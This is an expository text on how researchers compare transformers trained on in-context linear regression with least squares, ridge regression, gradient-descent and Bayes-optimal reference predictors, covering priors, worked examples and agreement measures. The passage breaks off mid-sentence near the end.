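# Comparing transformers with Bayes-optimal and classical reference algorithms in toy tasks

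## The regression task, the reference predictors and three kinds of claim

Transformers are the type of neural network behind current language models. Since 2022, researchers have also trained small transformers on artificial problems with known solutions, chiefly linear regression, which means fitting a linear rule to a handful of examples. They compare the network's predictions with those of a textbook method such as least squares, or with the best predictions anyone could make from the same examples. They do this because a trained network is a long list of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and a known algorithm that gives the same answers may describe what those numbers do. How good that description is depends on exactly what the network and the algorithm have in common, and papers often use the same words for quite different findings.

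### What goes in and what comes out

A transformer turns one sequence of vectors into another. In a language model, each input vector represents a token (a word or a piece of one), and the output at each position is used to predict the next token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets each position collect information from other positions through a weighted average, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds its results to the vectors it received, so later layers can build on earlier ones. In the common "causal" design, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

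The network's weights, the numbers that govern all these steps, change only during training. But a language model can pick up a task from examples in its input while its weights stay unchanged, which is called in-context learning. Given *maison* with "house", *chat* with "cat" and then *chien*, it continues with "dog". The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the prediction as $\hat y = T_\theta(C, x_\star)$, where the context $C$ and the query $x_\star$ vary from prompt to prompt and the weights $\theta$ stay fixed.

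With French nouns it is hard to tell whether the examples taught the model anything or merely pointed it to a task that it already knew from training. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, replaced translation with a problem that leaves no such doubt about what the training data contained. They draw a hidden weight vector $w$ of $d$ numbers from a normal distribution, draw inputs $x_i$ in the same way, and compute each label as $y_i = w^\top x_i$. Other experiments add noise to the labels. The prompt is the sequence

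$$(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{\text{query}}),$$

and the network has to output $w^\top x_{\text{query}}$ without ever receiving $w$. Each hidden vector defines one task, and the example pairs before the query are the context. The next prompt comes with a new $w$. What can carry over from one prompt to the next is a way of getting from examples to a prediction.

Garg and colleagues mostly used $d = 20$ and a network of 12 layers and 9.5 million weights. A label is a single number and an input is a vector, so they pad the label with zeros. A learned linear map then converts each to a 256-dimensional vector for the network to process, and another converts the output vector to a single number. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, instead reserve a separate slot for the label. In most of their experiments, von Oswald, Niklasson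 and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, pack each input and its label into one vector, so the network doesn't have to combine them itself. They put a zero in the query's label slot.

Training minimises the squared error, averaged over all prompt lengths:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\Big(T_\theta(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_i,y_i,x_{i+1})-y_{i+1}\Big)^2\right].$$

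The expectation is over hidden vectors and inputs. Because the network is causal, a single pass produces all $k+1$ predictions, from the one with no examples to the one with $k$. At each training step, Garg and colleagues generate 64 new prompts and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After 500,000 steps, the network has trained on 32 million tasks and no text.

Averaging over context lengths trains one network both for contexts too short to determine $w$ and for contexts more than long enough, which matters for any later comparison. Von Oswald and colleagues instead train only on the error for the final query, in most experiments with ten examples in ten dimensions. The usual plot in this field, error against context length, suits a network trained on the averaged error much better.

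### The reference predictors

A reference predictor is an explicit rule that turns the same context and query into a number. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the context inputs and $y$ the vector of their labels. Most of the rules below estimate a weight vector $\hat w$ and predict $x_\star^\top \hat w$.

Least squares picks the vector with the smallest squared error on the context:

$$\hat w = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

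The inverse exists only if the context contains $d$ linearly independent inputs. If it does, and the labels have no noise, $\hat w$ equals the hidden vector and the prediction is exact.

With fewer examples than dimensions, infinitely many vectors fit the context perfectly. The usual convention is to take the shortest of them, the minimum-norm solution:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_{w}\,\lVert w\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad Xw = y.$$

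When the labels are noiseless, this estimate is the projection of the hidden vector onto the span of the context inputs, so it is zero in every direction orthogonal to those inputs.

Ridge regression adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared norm of the weights, which pulls the whole estimate towards zero and makes it less sensitive to noise:

$$\hat w_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

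Gradient descent approaches the least-squares fit in small steps, each one against the slope of the error. A single step of size $\eta$ from $w = 0$ gives

$$\hat w = \frac{\eta}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i x_i, \qquad \hat y = \frac{\eta}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i\,(x_i^\top x_\star).$$

This step is a crude regression method, but it is a useful reference because it resembles what attention computes. Its prediction is a sum of labels, each weighted by the similarity between its input and the query, and an attention step computes sums of almost the same form. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down explicit weights with which a single simplified attention layer carries out exactly this step.

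The posterior mean starts from an assumption about where tasks come from, the task prior $p(w)$. Bayes' rule turns the prior and the context into a distribution $p(w \mid C)$ over the hidden vectors that remain plausible, and the predictor averages their answers:

$$\hat y = \int x_\star^\top w \; p(w \mid C)\, dw.$$

For squared error, the posterior mean is the Bayes-optimal predictor, meaning it has the lowest expected loss for the stated prior and noise. If the prior is normal with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$ in every direction, and the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior mean equals ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. As the noise approaches zero, it converges to minimum-norm least squares. In the noiseless task of Garg and colleagues, matching least squares and matching the Bayes-optimal predictor are therefore the same finding.

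A small example shows how these rules relate. The inputs are two-dimensional, the query is $(1, 0)$, and the context contains one example. In the left column of the table, that example has input $(1,1)$ and label 2. In the right column, it has input $(2,2)$ and label 4. The same vectors fit both contexts exactly, including $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$.

| Reference predictor | Input (1, 1), label 2 | Input (2, 2), label 4 |
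|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm least squares | 1 | 1 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 2 (the posterior mean if σ² = 2τ²) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| One gradient step, η = 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |

In the left column ridge regression and the gradient step give identical answers. Doubling the example drives them far apart.

### Why researchers use toy tasks

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) avoid natural language because it offers no true posterior against which to check a model. They instead use tasks they call "Bayesian wind tunnels". One is regression with three-dimensional inputs, six context examples and noise of known variance, where a formula gives the full distribution over possible labels for a query.

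An experimenter who knows the optimum can also tell how much of a network's error is unavoidable. If $d = 20$ and the labels are noiseless, ten examples determine the hidden vector along ten directions and leave the other ten undetermined. With standard normal weights and inputs, even the Bayes-optimal predictor then has an expected squared error of 10, against 20 for a rule that always answers zero. A network with an error of 10 on such prompts cannot do better, though without the reference it would look like a mediocre learner. *From Approximation to Emergence* draws the same distinction in general terms, separating error due to too little evidence in the prompt from error due to the network's failure to use the evidence.

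The setup is convenient but limited, because the networks are small and their training data come from one narrow family of problems. Garg and colleagues left open how far large language models do anything similar.

### Equal error, equal predictions, same algorithm

A sentence such as "the transformer performs ridge regression" can mean at least three things.

The claim that a network matches ridge regression may mean that the two have equal average error, but their predictions could still differ. If the right answer is 1, predictions of 0.5 and 1.5 both have a squared error of 0.25, though they are a full unit apart. The exception is a Bayes-optimal reference. Under squared error, any departure from the posterior mean raises the expected loss, so a network that reaches the optimal error on some distribution of prompts must also make nearly the same predictions as the reference on that distribution.

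It may mean, more strongly, that the two make equal or nearly equal predictions when given the same prompts. Akyürek and colleagues measure this with the squared prediction difference, the average squared gap between two predictors' outputs. They describe it as agreement at the output level, regardless of which algorithm produced the output. Such agreement is shown only for the set of prompts tested. Someone who tested only contexts like the one in the left column of the table would wrongly conclude that ridge regression and a gradient step are the same predictor.

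It may also mean that the network runs the algorithm, so that its internal states carry the algorithm's intermediate quantities and use them as the algorithm does. Equal predictions on every possible prompt would not establish this, because different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, one can compute the least-squares solution by inverting $X^\top X$ in a single operation, by adding the examples one at a time and correcting a running estimate, or by taking small gradient steps until the estimate stops changing. These methods reach the same answer through different intermediate quantities. *From Approximation to Emergence* also points out that a transformer can approximate the map from prompt to prediction without storing the weight vector $\hat w$ in any readable form.

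Careful writers also mix these meanings. Agarwal and colleagues write that their trained predictor "implements" the Bayesian posterior predictive, then explain that this is a claim about the input-output function. They are more careful when drawing conclusions about predictions from summary scores. Their main measure compares the network's uncertainty with the correct uncertainty. Two different distributions can be equally uncertain, so they check the full distributions separately on two of their other tasks.

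Von Oswald and colleagues give a cleaner example of testing the claims separately. They trained a single simplified attention layer on regression and compared it with one step of gradient descent. The two had the same loss, and their predictions and the linear models implied by those predictions matched almost perfectly. They then blended the trained weights with weights they had constructed by hand to perform a gradient step, and the blend also had the same loss. Only this last comparison involves the network's internals, and it was feasible because the layer is so simple.

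### Marr's levels

Cognitive science has older terms for the same distinction. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that one has to understand any information-processing device at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because addition meets the requirements that buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the bill, and a refund should cancel a purchase. The algorithmic level covers the notation and procedure it uses to add, for instance column by column with carrying. The implementation level covers the wheels or transistors that carry out the procedure.

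Regression fits this scheme well because the squared error, the task prior and the noise together single out the posterior mean, much as the shopper's requirements single out addition. A finding that a network's predictions equal the posterior mean is at the computational level. Whether the network computes them by gradient steps or by updating an inverse is an algorithmic-level question. Equal error alone is not enough to support either kind of claim, since it may not determine which function the network computes.

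Akyürek and colleagues place their behavioural comparisons at the computational level and treat the algorithmic level as a separate question, with its own experiments. Their wording is still a little loose, since they describe the computational-level aim as identifying the "kind of algorithms" that in-context learning implements. The word "implement" can also confuse readers, because in this literature the claim that a network implements gradient descent belongs to Marr's algorithmic level. His implementation level concerns the weights and units that realise the algorithm.

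The gap between the levels also exists outside neural networks. The OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, notes that describing what a system achieves typically leaves open how the system achieves it. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) cites the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's distinction, in which two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same basic operations to compute it.

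Weak equivalence is useful. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that an optimal benchmark helps even with a system that only roughly approximates it, because the system's departures from the optimum are what need explaining at another level of analysis.

### Why the algorithm matters to an auditor

People who want to understand or audit a network care about its algorithm because they cannot test every input. If the network and a reference predictor agree on a million prompts, they will probably agree on the next prompt of the same kind, but this is much weaker evidence about a new kind of prompt. Knowing the algorithm would help there. For example, someone who knew that a network takes one gradient step instead of solving the ridge equations could predict that doubling the inputs and labels would make its predictions less accurate. Marr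 observed that different algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits or deprived of information. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio dropped their own first algorithm for depth vision as a model of the brain, mainly because of evidence from perception experiments, but kept their theory of what the brain computes.

Richardson and colleagues describe a recent case from psychology, the language model Centaur, which was trained on more than ten million human choices. It predicts people's behaviour in experiments better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still fits their choices when experimenters remove the task instructions or make them misleading, so it is very unlikely to be using the instructions as people do.

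Von Oswald and colleagues connect their result to "mesa-optimization", the idea that training can produce a network which itself runs an optimisation procedure. Error curves cannot show whether a given network contains such a procedure, because that is a question about its algorithm.

How transformers perform in-context regression remains an open question. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) lists rival accounts in which the transformer carries out gradient descent, performs implicit Bayesian inference, selects among several algorithms, or executes no algorithm and picks up structure from the examples. It also reports that a network can do well at regression through a shortcut that works only on its training distribution, which is a counterexample to the common inference that strong performance implies a generalisable procedure.

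## Choosing and computing the reference predictor

The best possible predictor has no definition without a task prior, a model of the label noise and a loss. Once these are specified, deriving the reference for linear regression with squared error usually takes only a few lines of algebra. Deciding which reference a given network should match is harder.

### Why the posterior mean is optimal

Take one context $C$ and one query $x_\star$, and let $m$ be the posterior mean of the query's label $y$. For any prediction $\hat y$,

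$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y-y)^2\mid C,x_\star\big]=(\hat y-m)^2+\operatorname{Var}(y\mid C,x_\star).$$

The cross term vanishes because $y-m$ averages to zero. The variance does not depend on $\hat y$, so the best choice is $\hat y=m$. This holds for every context of every length, so predicting $m$ minimises every term of the training loss.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) averages this identity over prompts and names its two parts. The "Bayes gap" is the average of $(\hat y-m)^2$, which equals the excess risk, and better training can reduce it. The "posterior variance" is the same for every predictor and shrinks only as the context grows. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) shows that, for query inputs with identity covariance, the posterior variance can be computed as the trace of the posterior covariance of $w$. This applies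 when the target is the noiseless value $w^\top x_\star$. Scoring against noisy labels adds $\sigma^2$ to every predictor's error and leaves the optimal prediction unchanged.

If the inputs alone carry no information about $w$, their probability cancels in Bayes' rule, so the formula for $m$ does not depend on their distribution. An experimenter can therefore stretch or rotate the test inputs and keep the same reference.

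### From a Gaussian prior to ridge regression

Suppose the weights have a normal prior with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$ in every direction, and the label noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives

$$p(w\mid C)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\tau^2}\right).$$

The exponent is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is normal too, and the mean of a normal distribution is also its peak. To find the peak, flip the sign of the exponent, multiply by $2\sigma^2$ and minimise

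$$\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

This is the ridge objective with $\lambda=\sigma^2/\tau^2$. Setting its gradient to zero gives $(X^\top X+\lambda I)\,w=X^\top y$, the formula from the previous section.

*Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) does the same calculation for a normal prior with any mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. The posterior mean becomes

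$$\left(\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2}+\Sigma_0^{-1}\right)^{-1}\left(\frac{X^\top y}{\sigma^2}+\Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0\right).$$

This estimate shrinks towards $\mu_0$ instead of zero, and with no examples it predicts $\mu_0^\top x_\star$, so ordinary ridge regression is the wrong reference for a network trained on such tasks.

Along an eigenvector of $X^\top X$ with eigenvalue $s^2>0$, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares estimate by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$, which tends to 1 as the noise, and therefore $\lambda$, tends to zero. In a direction orthogonal to every context input, the ridge estimate is zero for every positive $\lambda$, and so also in the limit. The limit is therefore an exact fit with no component outside the span of the inputs, which is minimum-norm least squares. This result depends on the prior having equal variance in all directions. With unequal variances, the limit still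 fits the examples exactly but generally doesn't have the smallest norm.

### Why lambda looks different from paper to paper

Authors scale the inputs, weights and loss to suit their own purposes, and $\lambda$ changes with them. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, draw weights with variance $1/d$ and define ridge regression, for $N$ examples, as the minimiser of

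$$\frac{1}{2N}\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

Multiplying the objective by $2N$ gives the summed squared error plus a ridge penalty with coefficient $N\lambda$. The optimal coefficient is $\sigma^2/\tau^2=d\sigma^2$, so in this notation $\lambda=d\sigma^2/N$. $\lambda$ therefore falls as the context grows, although the predictor is the same ridge regression throughout.

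*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) gives the weights variance 1 and sets $\lambda$ to the noise variance $\sigma^2$. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) also sets $\lambda$ to the noise variance, but its inputs have variance $1/d$.

| Source | Input variance | Weight variance | λ as written | λ for the summed squared error |
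|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | 1 | τ² | σ²/τ² | σ²/τ² |
| Raventós and colleagues | 1 | 1 | σ² | σ² |
| Bai and colleagues | 1 | 1/d | dσ²/N | dσ² |
| Lu and colleagues | 1/d | 1 | σ² | σ² |

The same noise variance can also give very different signal-to-noise ratios. With $d=8$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, the noiseless label has variance 8 in the setup of Raventós and colleagues and variance 1 in the other two setups with fixed weight variance, so the noise variance is eight times as large relative to the signal variance in those two.

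Recomputing a paper's constants before copying them can catch errors. For an experiment in 8, 16, 24 and 32 dimensions, Raventós and colleagues list noise variances of 0.5, 0.707, 0.866 and 1, which they say keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant. The ratio is constant only if these numbers are standard deviations, which is consistent with the variance of 0.25 they use elsewhere for eight dimensions. Using 0.5 as the variance in the ridge formula for eight dimensions would double the optimal penalty. Their derivation of ridge regression also drops a factor of ½ from both terms of the exponent. This doesn't affect the posterior mean, but a posterior covariance read from the same line would be half the correct value.

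### A finite list of tasks

In many experiments the training tasks come from a fixed list $w_1,\dots,w_M$, and each new prompt uses one of them at random with fresh inputs and noise. The prior then puts probability $1/M$ on each listed vector, and the integral in the posterior mean becomes a sum:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert y-Xw_i\rVert^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert y-Xw_l\rVert^2\big)} .$$

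This is the finite-task Bayes predictor, which Raventós and colleagues call dMMSE, for "discrete minimum mean squared error". It estimates the task vector by averaging the listed vectors, each weighted by the likelihood of the observed labels under that vector. With no examples, the estimate is their unweighted average. As examples accumulate, one vector usually has nearly all the weight.

*Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes* (2026) points out that averages like this, whose weights fall off exponentially with squared distance, coincide with a version of the attention operation. Ridge regression can return any vector in the span of the inputs, but the finite-task estimate always stays within the region between the listed vectors, even if they all fit badly. If the list is a random sample from a normal distribution, the two references converge as the list grows. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues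 note in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) that for a list of fixed length, the two differ most when the context is short, especially when there are no more examples than dimensions.

Evaluating the formula directly can cause numerical underflow. In the main setup of Raventós and colleagues, with eight dimensions and noise variance 0.25, a wrong task's predictions typically miss each label by about 4. After 15 examples, the exponent in its term is near −490, and $e^{-490}$ is far below the smallest positive number single precision can represent. If the prompt's true task is not on the list, every term in the sum may round to zero, and the program then divides zero by zero. The standard remedy is to subtract the largest exponent from every exponent before exponentiating, which leaves the ratios between terms unchanged.

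### One prompt, four predictions

The first prompt in the previous section's table has one example, with input $(1,1)$ and label 2, and the query $(1,0)$. If we now set $\sigma^2=0.25$ and $\tau^2=1$, then $\lambda=0.25$.

Minimum-norm least squares doesn't depend on the noise level, so its estimate is still $(1,1)$ and it predicts 1. $X^\top X$ has a single non-zero eigenvalue, $s^2=2$, so ridge regression multiplies this estimate by $2/2.25$ and predicts 0.889.

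The gradient step of size 0.25, taken from zero on half the squared error, does not depend on the noise level either. It again gives $(0.5,0.5)$ and a prediction of 0.5.

For the finite-task predictor, suppose the list contains $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The vector $(2,0)$ fits the label exactly, so its unnormalised weight is $e^0=1$. The vector $(0,1)$ misses by 1, so its weight is $e^{-1/0.5}=e^{-2}=0.135$. After normalisation the weights are 0.881 and 0.119, and the prediction is $0.881\times 2=1.76$.

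| Reference predictor | Estimated weights | Prediction | Excess expected squared error if the prior is Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm least squares | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.012 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 0.25 | (0.889, 0.889) | 0.889 | 0 |
| One gradient step, size 0.25 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.151 |
| Finite-task Bayes predictor | (1.76, 0.12) | 1.76 | 0.762 |

By the identity above, the last column is the squared distance from the ridge prediction. For comparison, the posterior variance of the noiseless answer under the Gaussian prior is 0.556, because one example leaves the difference between the two weights undetermined. If the tasks came from the two-item list instead, the finite-task predictor would be optimal and ridge regression would have the excess of 0.762.

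### Mixtures of noise levels and task families

Suppose the noise level also varies between prompts and nobody tells the predictor which one applies. Bai and colleagues study this case with $K$ possible noise variances. The Bayes-optimal predictor computes one ridge prediction for each variance and averages them, with weights that depend on the context:

$$\hat y=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(k\mid C)\;x_\star^\top\hat w_{\lambda_k},\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\tau^2}.$$

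The weight $p(k\mid C)$ is proportional to the prior probability of noise level $k$ times the density of the observed labels at that noise level. For a Gaussian prior on $w$, the labels are jointly normal with mean zero and covariance $\tau^2XX^\top+\sigma_k^2I$, so the density is easy to compute.

In the worked prompt, let the noise variance be 0.25 or 4 with equal probability. The two ridge predictions are 0.889 and 0.333, with weights 0.484 and 0.516, so the mixture predicts 0.60. If the label is 6 instead of 2, each ridge prediction triples, but the weight on the high-noise prediction rises to 0.989 because such a large label is much more plausible under high noise. The mixture then predicts only 1.02. Ridge regression with a fixed $\lambda$ cannot reproduce this behaviour because its prediction always triples when the labels triple.

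The same method works for a mixture of task families. One computes the posterior mean within each family, then averages these means, weighting each by the posterior probability of its family. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) uses a mixture of two normal distributions as the prior and plots the network against the optimal predictors for the mixture and for each component alone. The single-component curves are useful controls because they show how badly a network would do if it assumed the same component on every prompt.

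A mixture reference is easy to confuse with an oracle, which is also given the noise level or the task family. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024), the oracle is ridge regression with the true noise variance of each prompt. The networks are not given this variance, so doing worse than the oracle does not show that they are suboptimal. Wakayama and Suzuki plot both references for a mixture of linear and nonlinear tasks. The gap between the two is the extra error from not knowing the family, and they prove that under certain conditions it shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The choice of reference may hardly matter with a dozen examples, but it can determine whether a network looks optimal with only two.

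### When there is no formula

Small changes to the problem can remove the closed form. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) contrasts linear regression, which has an exact predictive distribution under a Gaussian prior, with logistic regression, which typically has none. *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) notes that if a new mixture of regressions were drawn for every prompt, computing the posterior mean would require a high-dimensional integral. Even when the exact form of the posterior is known, its mean can be intractable to compute, as with the finite mixture of standard distributions derived in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026).

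With two or three weights, one can replace the integral with a sum over a grid of possible vectors. The simplest Monte Carlo method is to draw many vectors from the prior and use them as the list in the finite-task formula. The estimate converges to the true posterior mean as the number of draws grows. A low effective number of draws, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, is a warning sign. If 100,000 draws have an effective number of 3, about three vectors hold nearly all the posterior weight and the estimate is unreliable.

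This method becomes impractical in high dimensions. Lu and colleagues explain that a finite-task predictor needs a list that grows exponentially with $d$ to do well on new tasks, and random draws from the prior have the same problem. Beyond a few dimensions, the usual choice is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits weight vectors in proportion to their posterior probability. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) compares a transformer with MCMC and with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. MCMC is the safer reference because longer runs reduce its error, while variational inference keeps any error from the simpler distribution.

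An approximate reference has an error of its own, and the experimenter should measure it before attributing any difference to the network:

- Run the same code on a Gaussian prior and compare the output with ridge regression.
- Halve the grid spacing, or repeat the sampling with new random numbers. For two independent runs, half the average squared difference estimates the error variance of one run. The squared prediction difference between network and reference is too large by about that amount.
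- Compare the losses. If the network beats the reference by more than sampling error on prompts from the stated prior, then either the code has a bug or the formula contains the wrong prior or noise variance.

An exact formula can still lose accuracy when it is converted for comparison with a network's output. Agarwal and colleagues have a closed-form predictive distribution, but their network outputs probabilities for 41 bins between −5 and 5. They put the range's coverage above 99.9%, but averaged over prompts from the distributions they describe, about 1.5% of query labels fall outside it. For those labels, the result depends on how the code treats the outermost bins.

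### The training prior or the ideal prior

When every training prompt has a freshly drawn task, as in the experiments of Garg and colleagues, the only natural prior is the distribution the tasks are drawn from. Raventós and colleagues instead draw a finite list of tasks from a Gaussian and train on that list, which gives two candidate priors: the training distribution, which is uniform over the list, and the ideal distribution, which is the Gaussian. The uniform prior gives the finite-task predictor, which is optimal for the listed tasks, and the Gaussian prior gives ridge regression, which is optimal for new tasks drawn from the Gaussian.

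The choice of reference depends on the question. The finite-task predictor minimises the training loss, so comparing the network with it shows whether training succeeded. Ridge regression is the better reference for testing whether the network can handle new tasks. A network that matches ridge regression after training on a short list of tasks has not minimised its training loss, though most people would prefer that outcome. A later section covers an experiment that varies the length of the list to show which reference a network follows.

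Calling the network "Bayesian" therefore means little unless the prior is named. Matching one prior's posterior mean also doesn't rule out other priors. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, give an example with input $(1,1)$ and label 1. A Gaussian prior and a "spike-and-slab" prior, which favours weights at or near zero, both give a posterior mean of $(0.5,0.5)$, so both predict 0 at the query $(1,-1)$. But the predictive distribution has one peak under the Gaussian prior and two under the spike-and-slab prior, and comparing point predictions cannot detect this difference.

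### Whether to tune the reference

If $\lambda$ is set from the known noise and prior variances, ridge regression has nothing to adjust, and the network's predictions can disagree with it. If the experimenter instead searches for the $\lambda$ that brings ridge regression closest to the network, some of the agreement results from the search. On the worked prompt, $\lambda=2$ makes ridge regression agree exactly with one gradient step, as the previous section's table showed. For any prediction between 0 and 1 on that prompt, some positive $\lambda$ makes ridge regression match it.

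Fitting $\lambda$ is still informative if there is an independent value to compare the result with. Akyürek and colleagues compared their network with ridge regression at several values of $\lambda$ while varying both the noise and the prior variance. In every setting the best-fitting value was the Bayes-optimal one, though another value could easily have fit better. If theory gives no such value, the experimenter can fit $\lambda$ on one set of prompts and report the agreement on another, preferably with different context lengths or input sizes.

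A reference can also be tuned for accuracy, without using the network's outputs. The constant ridge baseline in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* uses a single noise estimate for all prompts, tuned separately for each mixture of noise levels. Raventós and colleagues replace each vector in their finite list with a small Gaussian cloud and use simulations to find the cloud width that works best on new tasks. Both procedures look for the simple method's best setting, so a network that still outperforms it must be doing something the method cannot do at any setting.

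The size of a gradient step calls for the same treatment. For standard normal inputs and $k$ examples, the step from zero with the lowest expected error has size

$$\eta=\frac{k}{k+d+1+\lambda},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2},$$

in the notation of the previous section. For the worked prompt this gives 0.235, so the step of 0.25 in the table was close to the best available.

### Holding a small network to a fair standard

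A one-layer network may be unable to express the Bayes-optimal predictor. Lu and colleagues analyse linear attention, a simplified layer without softmax normalisation or a feed-forward network. In their reduced version, the prediction depends on the context only through the sums $\sum_i y_ix_i$ and $\sum_i y_i^2$. Two contexts with the same sums therefore get the same prediction, even if least squares would give quite different predictions for them.

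The best gradient step shows how much this can cost. Its expected squared error on the noiseless answer is

$$d\tau^2\,\frac{d+1+\lambda}{k+d+1+\lambda}.$$

With 20 dimensions, ten noiseless examples and $\tau^2=1$, this error is 13.5, against the optimum of 10 from the previous section. With 40 examples, least squares is exact, while the best gradient step still has an error of 6.9. A one-layer network with that error would seem to have failed when compared with least squares, though it may have learned the best rule of its kind. Theorems about when training leads to such a rule are best discussed with the evidence on the network's internals.

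It makes sense to report both the gap between the Bayes-optimal predictor and the best rule the architecture can express, which measures the error due to the architecture, and the gap between that rule and the trained network, which measures the error due to imperfect training. If the network is compared only with the best rule its architecture can express, it can appear optimal even when the architecture is weak.

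For deep networks, the restricted reference usually can't be computed, because nobody knows how to find the best predictor among all settings of, for example, twelve softmax layers. It also matters less, because the best deep network may be close to Bayes-optimal anyway. Bai and colleagues prove that, given enough examples, some transformer comes within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal loss on Gaussian linear regression, with a number of layers that grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Their proof uses a simpler function in place of softmax and does not show that training would find those weights. Still, it suggests that if a deep network does much worse than ridge regression on this task, the cause is its training rather than too few layers.

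## Measuring how close the network is to the reference

Researchers can give the network and a reference the same prompts and compare their average errors, their individual predictions, the weight vectors those predictions imply, their gradients or their full probability distributions. Each measure leaves something out, so a network can be close to a reference by one measure and far from it by another.

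### Error curves, excess risk and prediction differences

An error curve plots the expected squared error of a predictor $f$ for each context length $k$:

$$L_k(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(C_k,x_\star)-y)^2\big].$$

Garg and colleagues plot the network's curve beside those of least squares, two cruder methods and a rule that always outputs zero. The plot makes it easy to see whether the network keeps improving as the context grows and where it does worse than a reference. It doesn't show whether the network and a reference agree on individual prompts.

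Excess risk removes the unavoidable part by subtracting the error of the Bayes-optimal predictor $m$:

$$R_k(f)=L_k(f)-L_k(m).$$

If the optimal error is 0.250, networks with errors of 0.251 and 0.260 have almost the same error curve, but the second has ten times the excess risk.

The squared prediction difference compares two predictors directly:

$$\mathrm{SPD}(f,g)=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(C,x_\star)-g(C,x_\star))^2\big].$$

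This formula does not use the query's label. A small value means that the predictors agree on typical prompts from the sampled distribution, but they may still disagree badly on kinds of prompts that are rare in it.

### In a matched test, excess risk is a distance

In a matched test, as the previous section showed, a prediction's expected squared error is its squared distance from $m$ plus a variance that is the same for every predictor. Subtracting the error of $m$ cancels the variance, and averaging over prompts gives

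$$R(f)=\mathrm{SPD}(f,m).$$

A network with almost no excess risk therefore needs no separate test of agreement with the optimum. The identity is also a good check on the code, because excess risk and squared prediction difference estimate the same number. If they differ by more than sampling error, the supposed optimum is not optimal for the test prompts.

The identity no longer holds in a shifted test, where the prompts have a different posterior mean $m'$. The network's error minus that of $m$ is then the average of $(f-m)^2+2(f-m)(m-m')$. The second term can be positive or negative, so the network may have a lower error than $m$.

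Measuring the distance to $m'$ instead restores the identity. Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Universal priors*, where the task is to estimate many Poisson rates from one count each, without knowing the distribution of the rates. They define regret as the excess squared error over an estimator that is given this distribution, and rewrite it as the mean squared distance to that estimator's answers. Their transformer trains on many simulated distributions, so its training target is a different posterior mean. The distance to that target measures how well training worked, whereas regret measures how well the trained network estimates rates drawn from the test distribution.

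### References that are not optimal

Other references lack this guarantee. Suppose that on every prompt the network predicts 0.1 above the optimum and the reference predicts 0.1 below it. Both have an excess risk of 0.01, so their error curves coincide, but the squared difference between their predictions is $0.2^2=0.04$.

The triangle inequality limits how large the disagreement can be:

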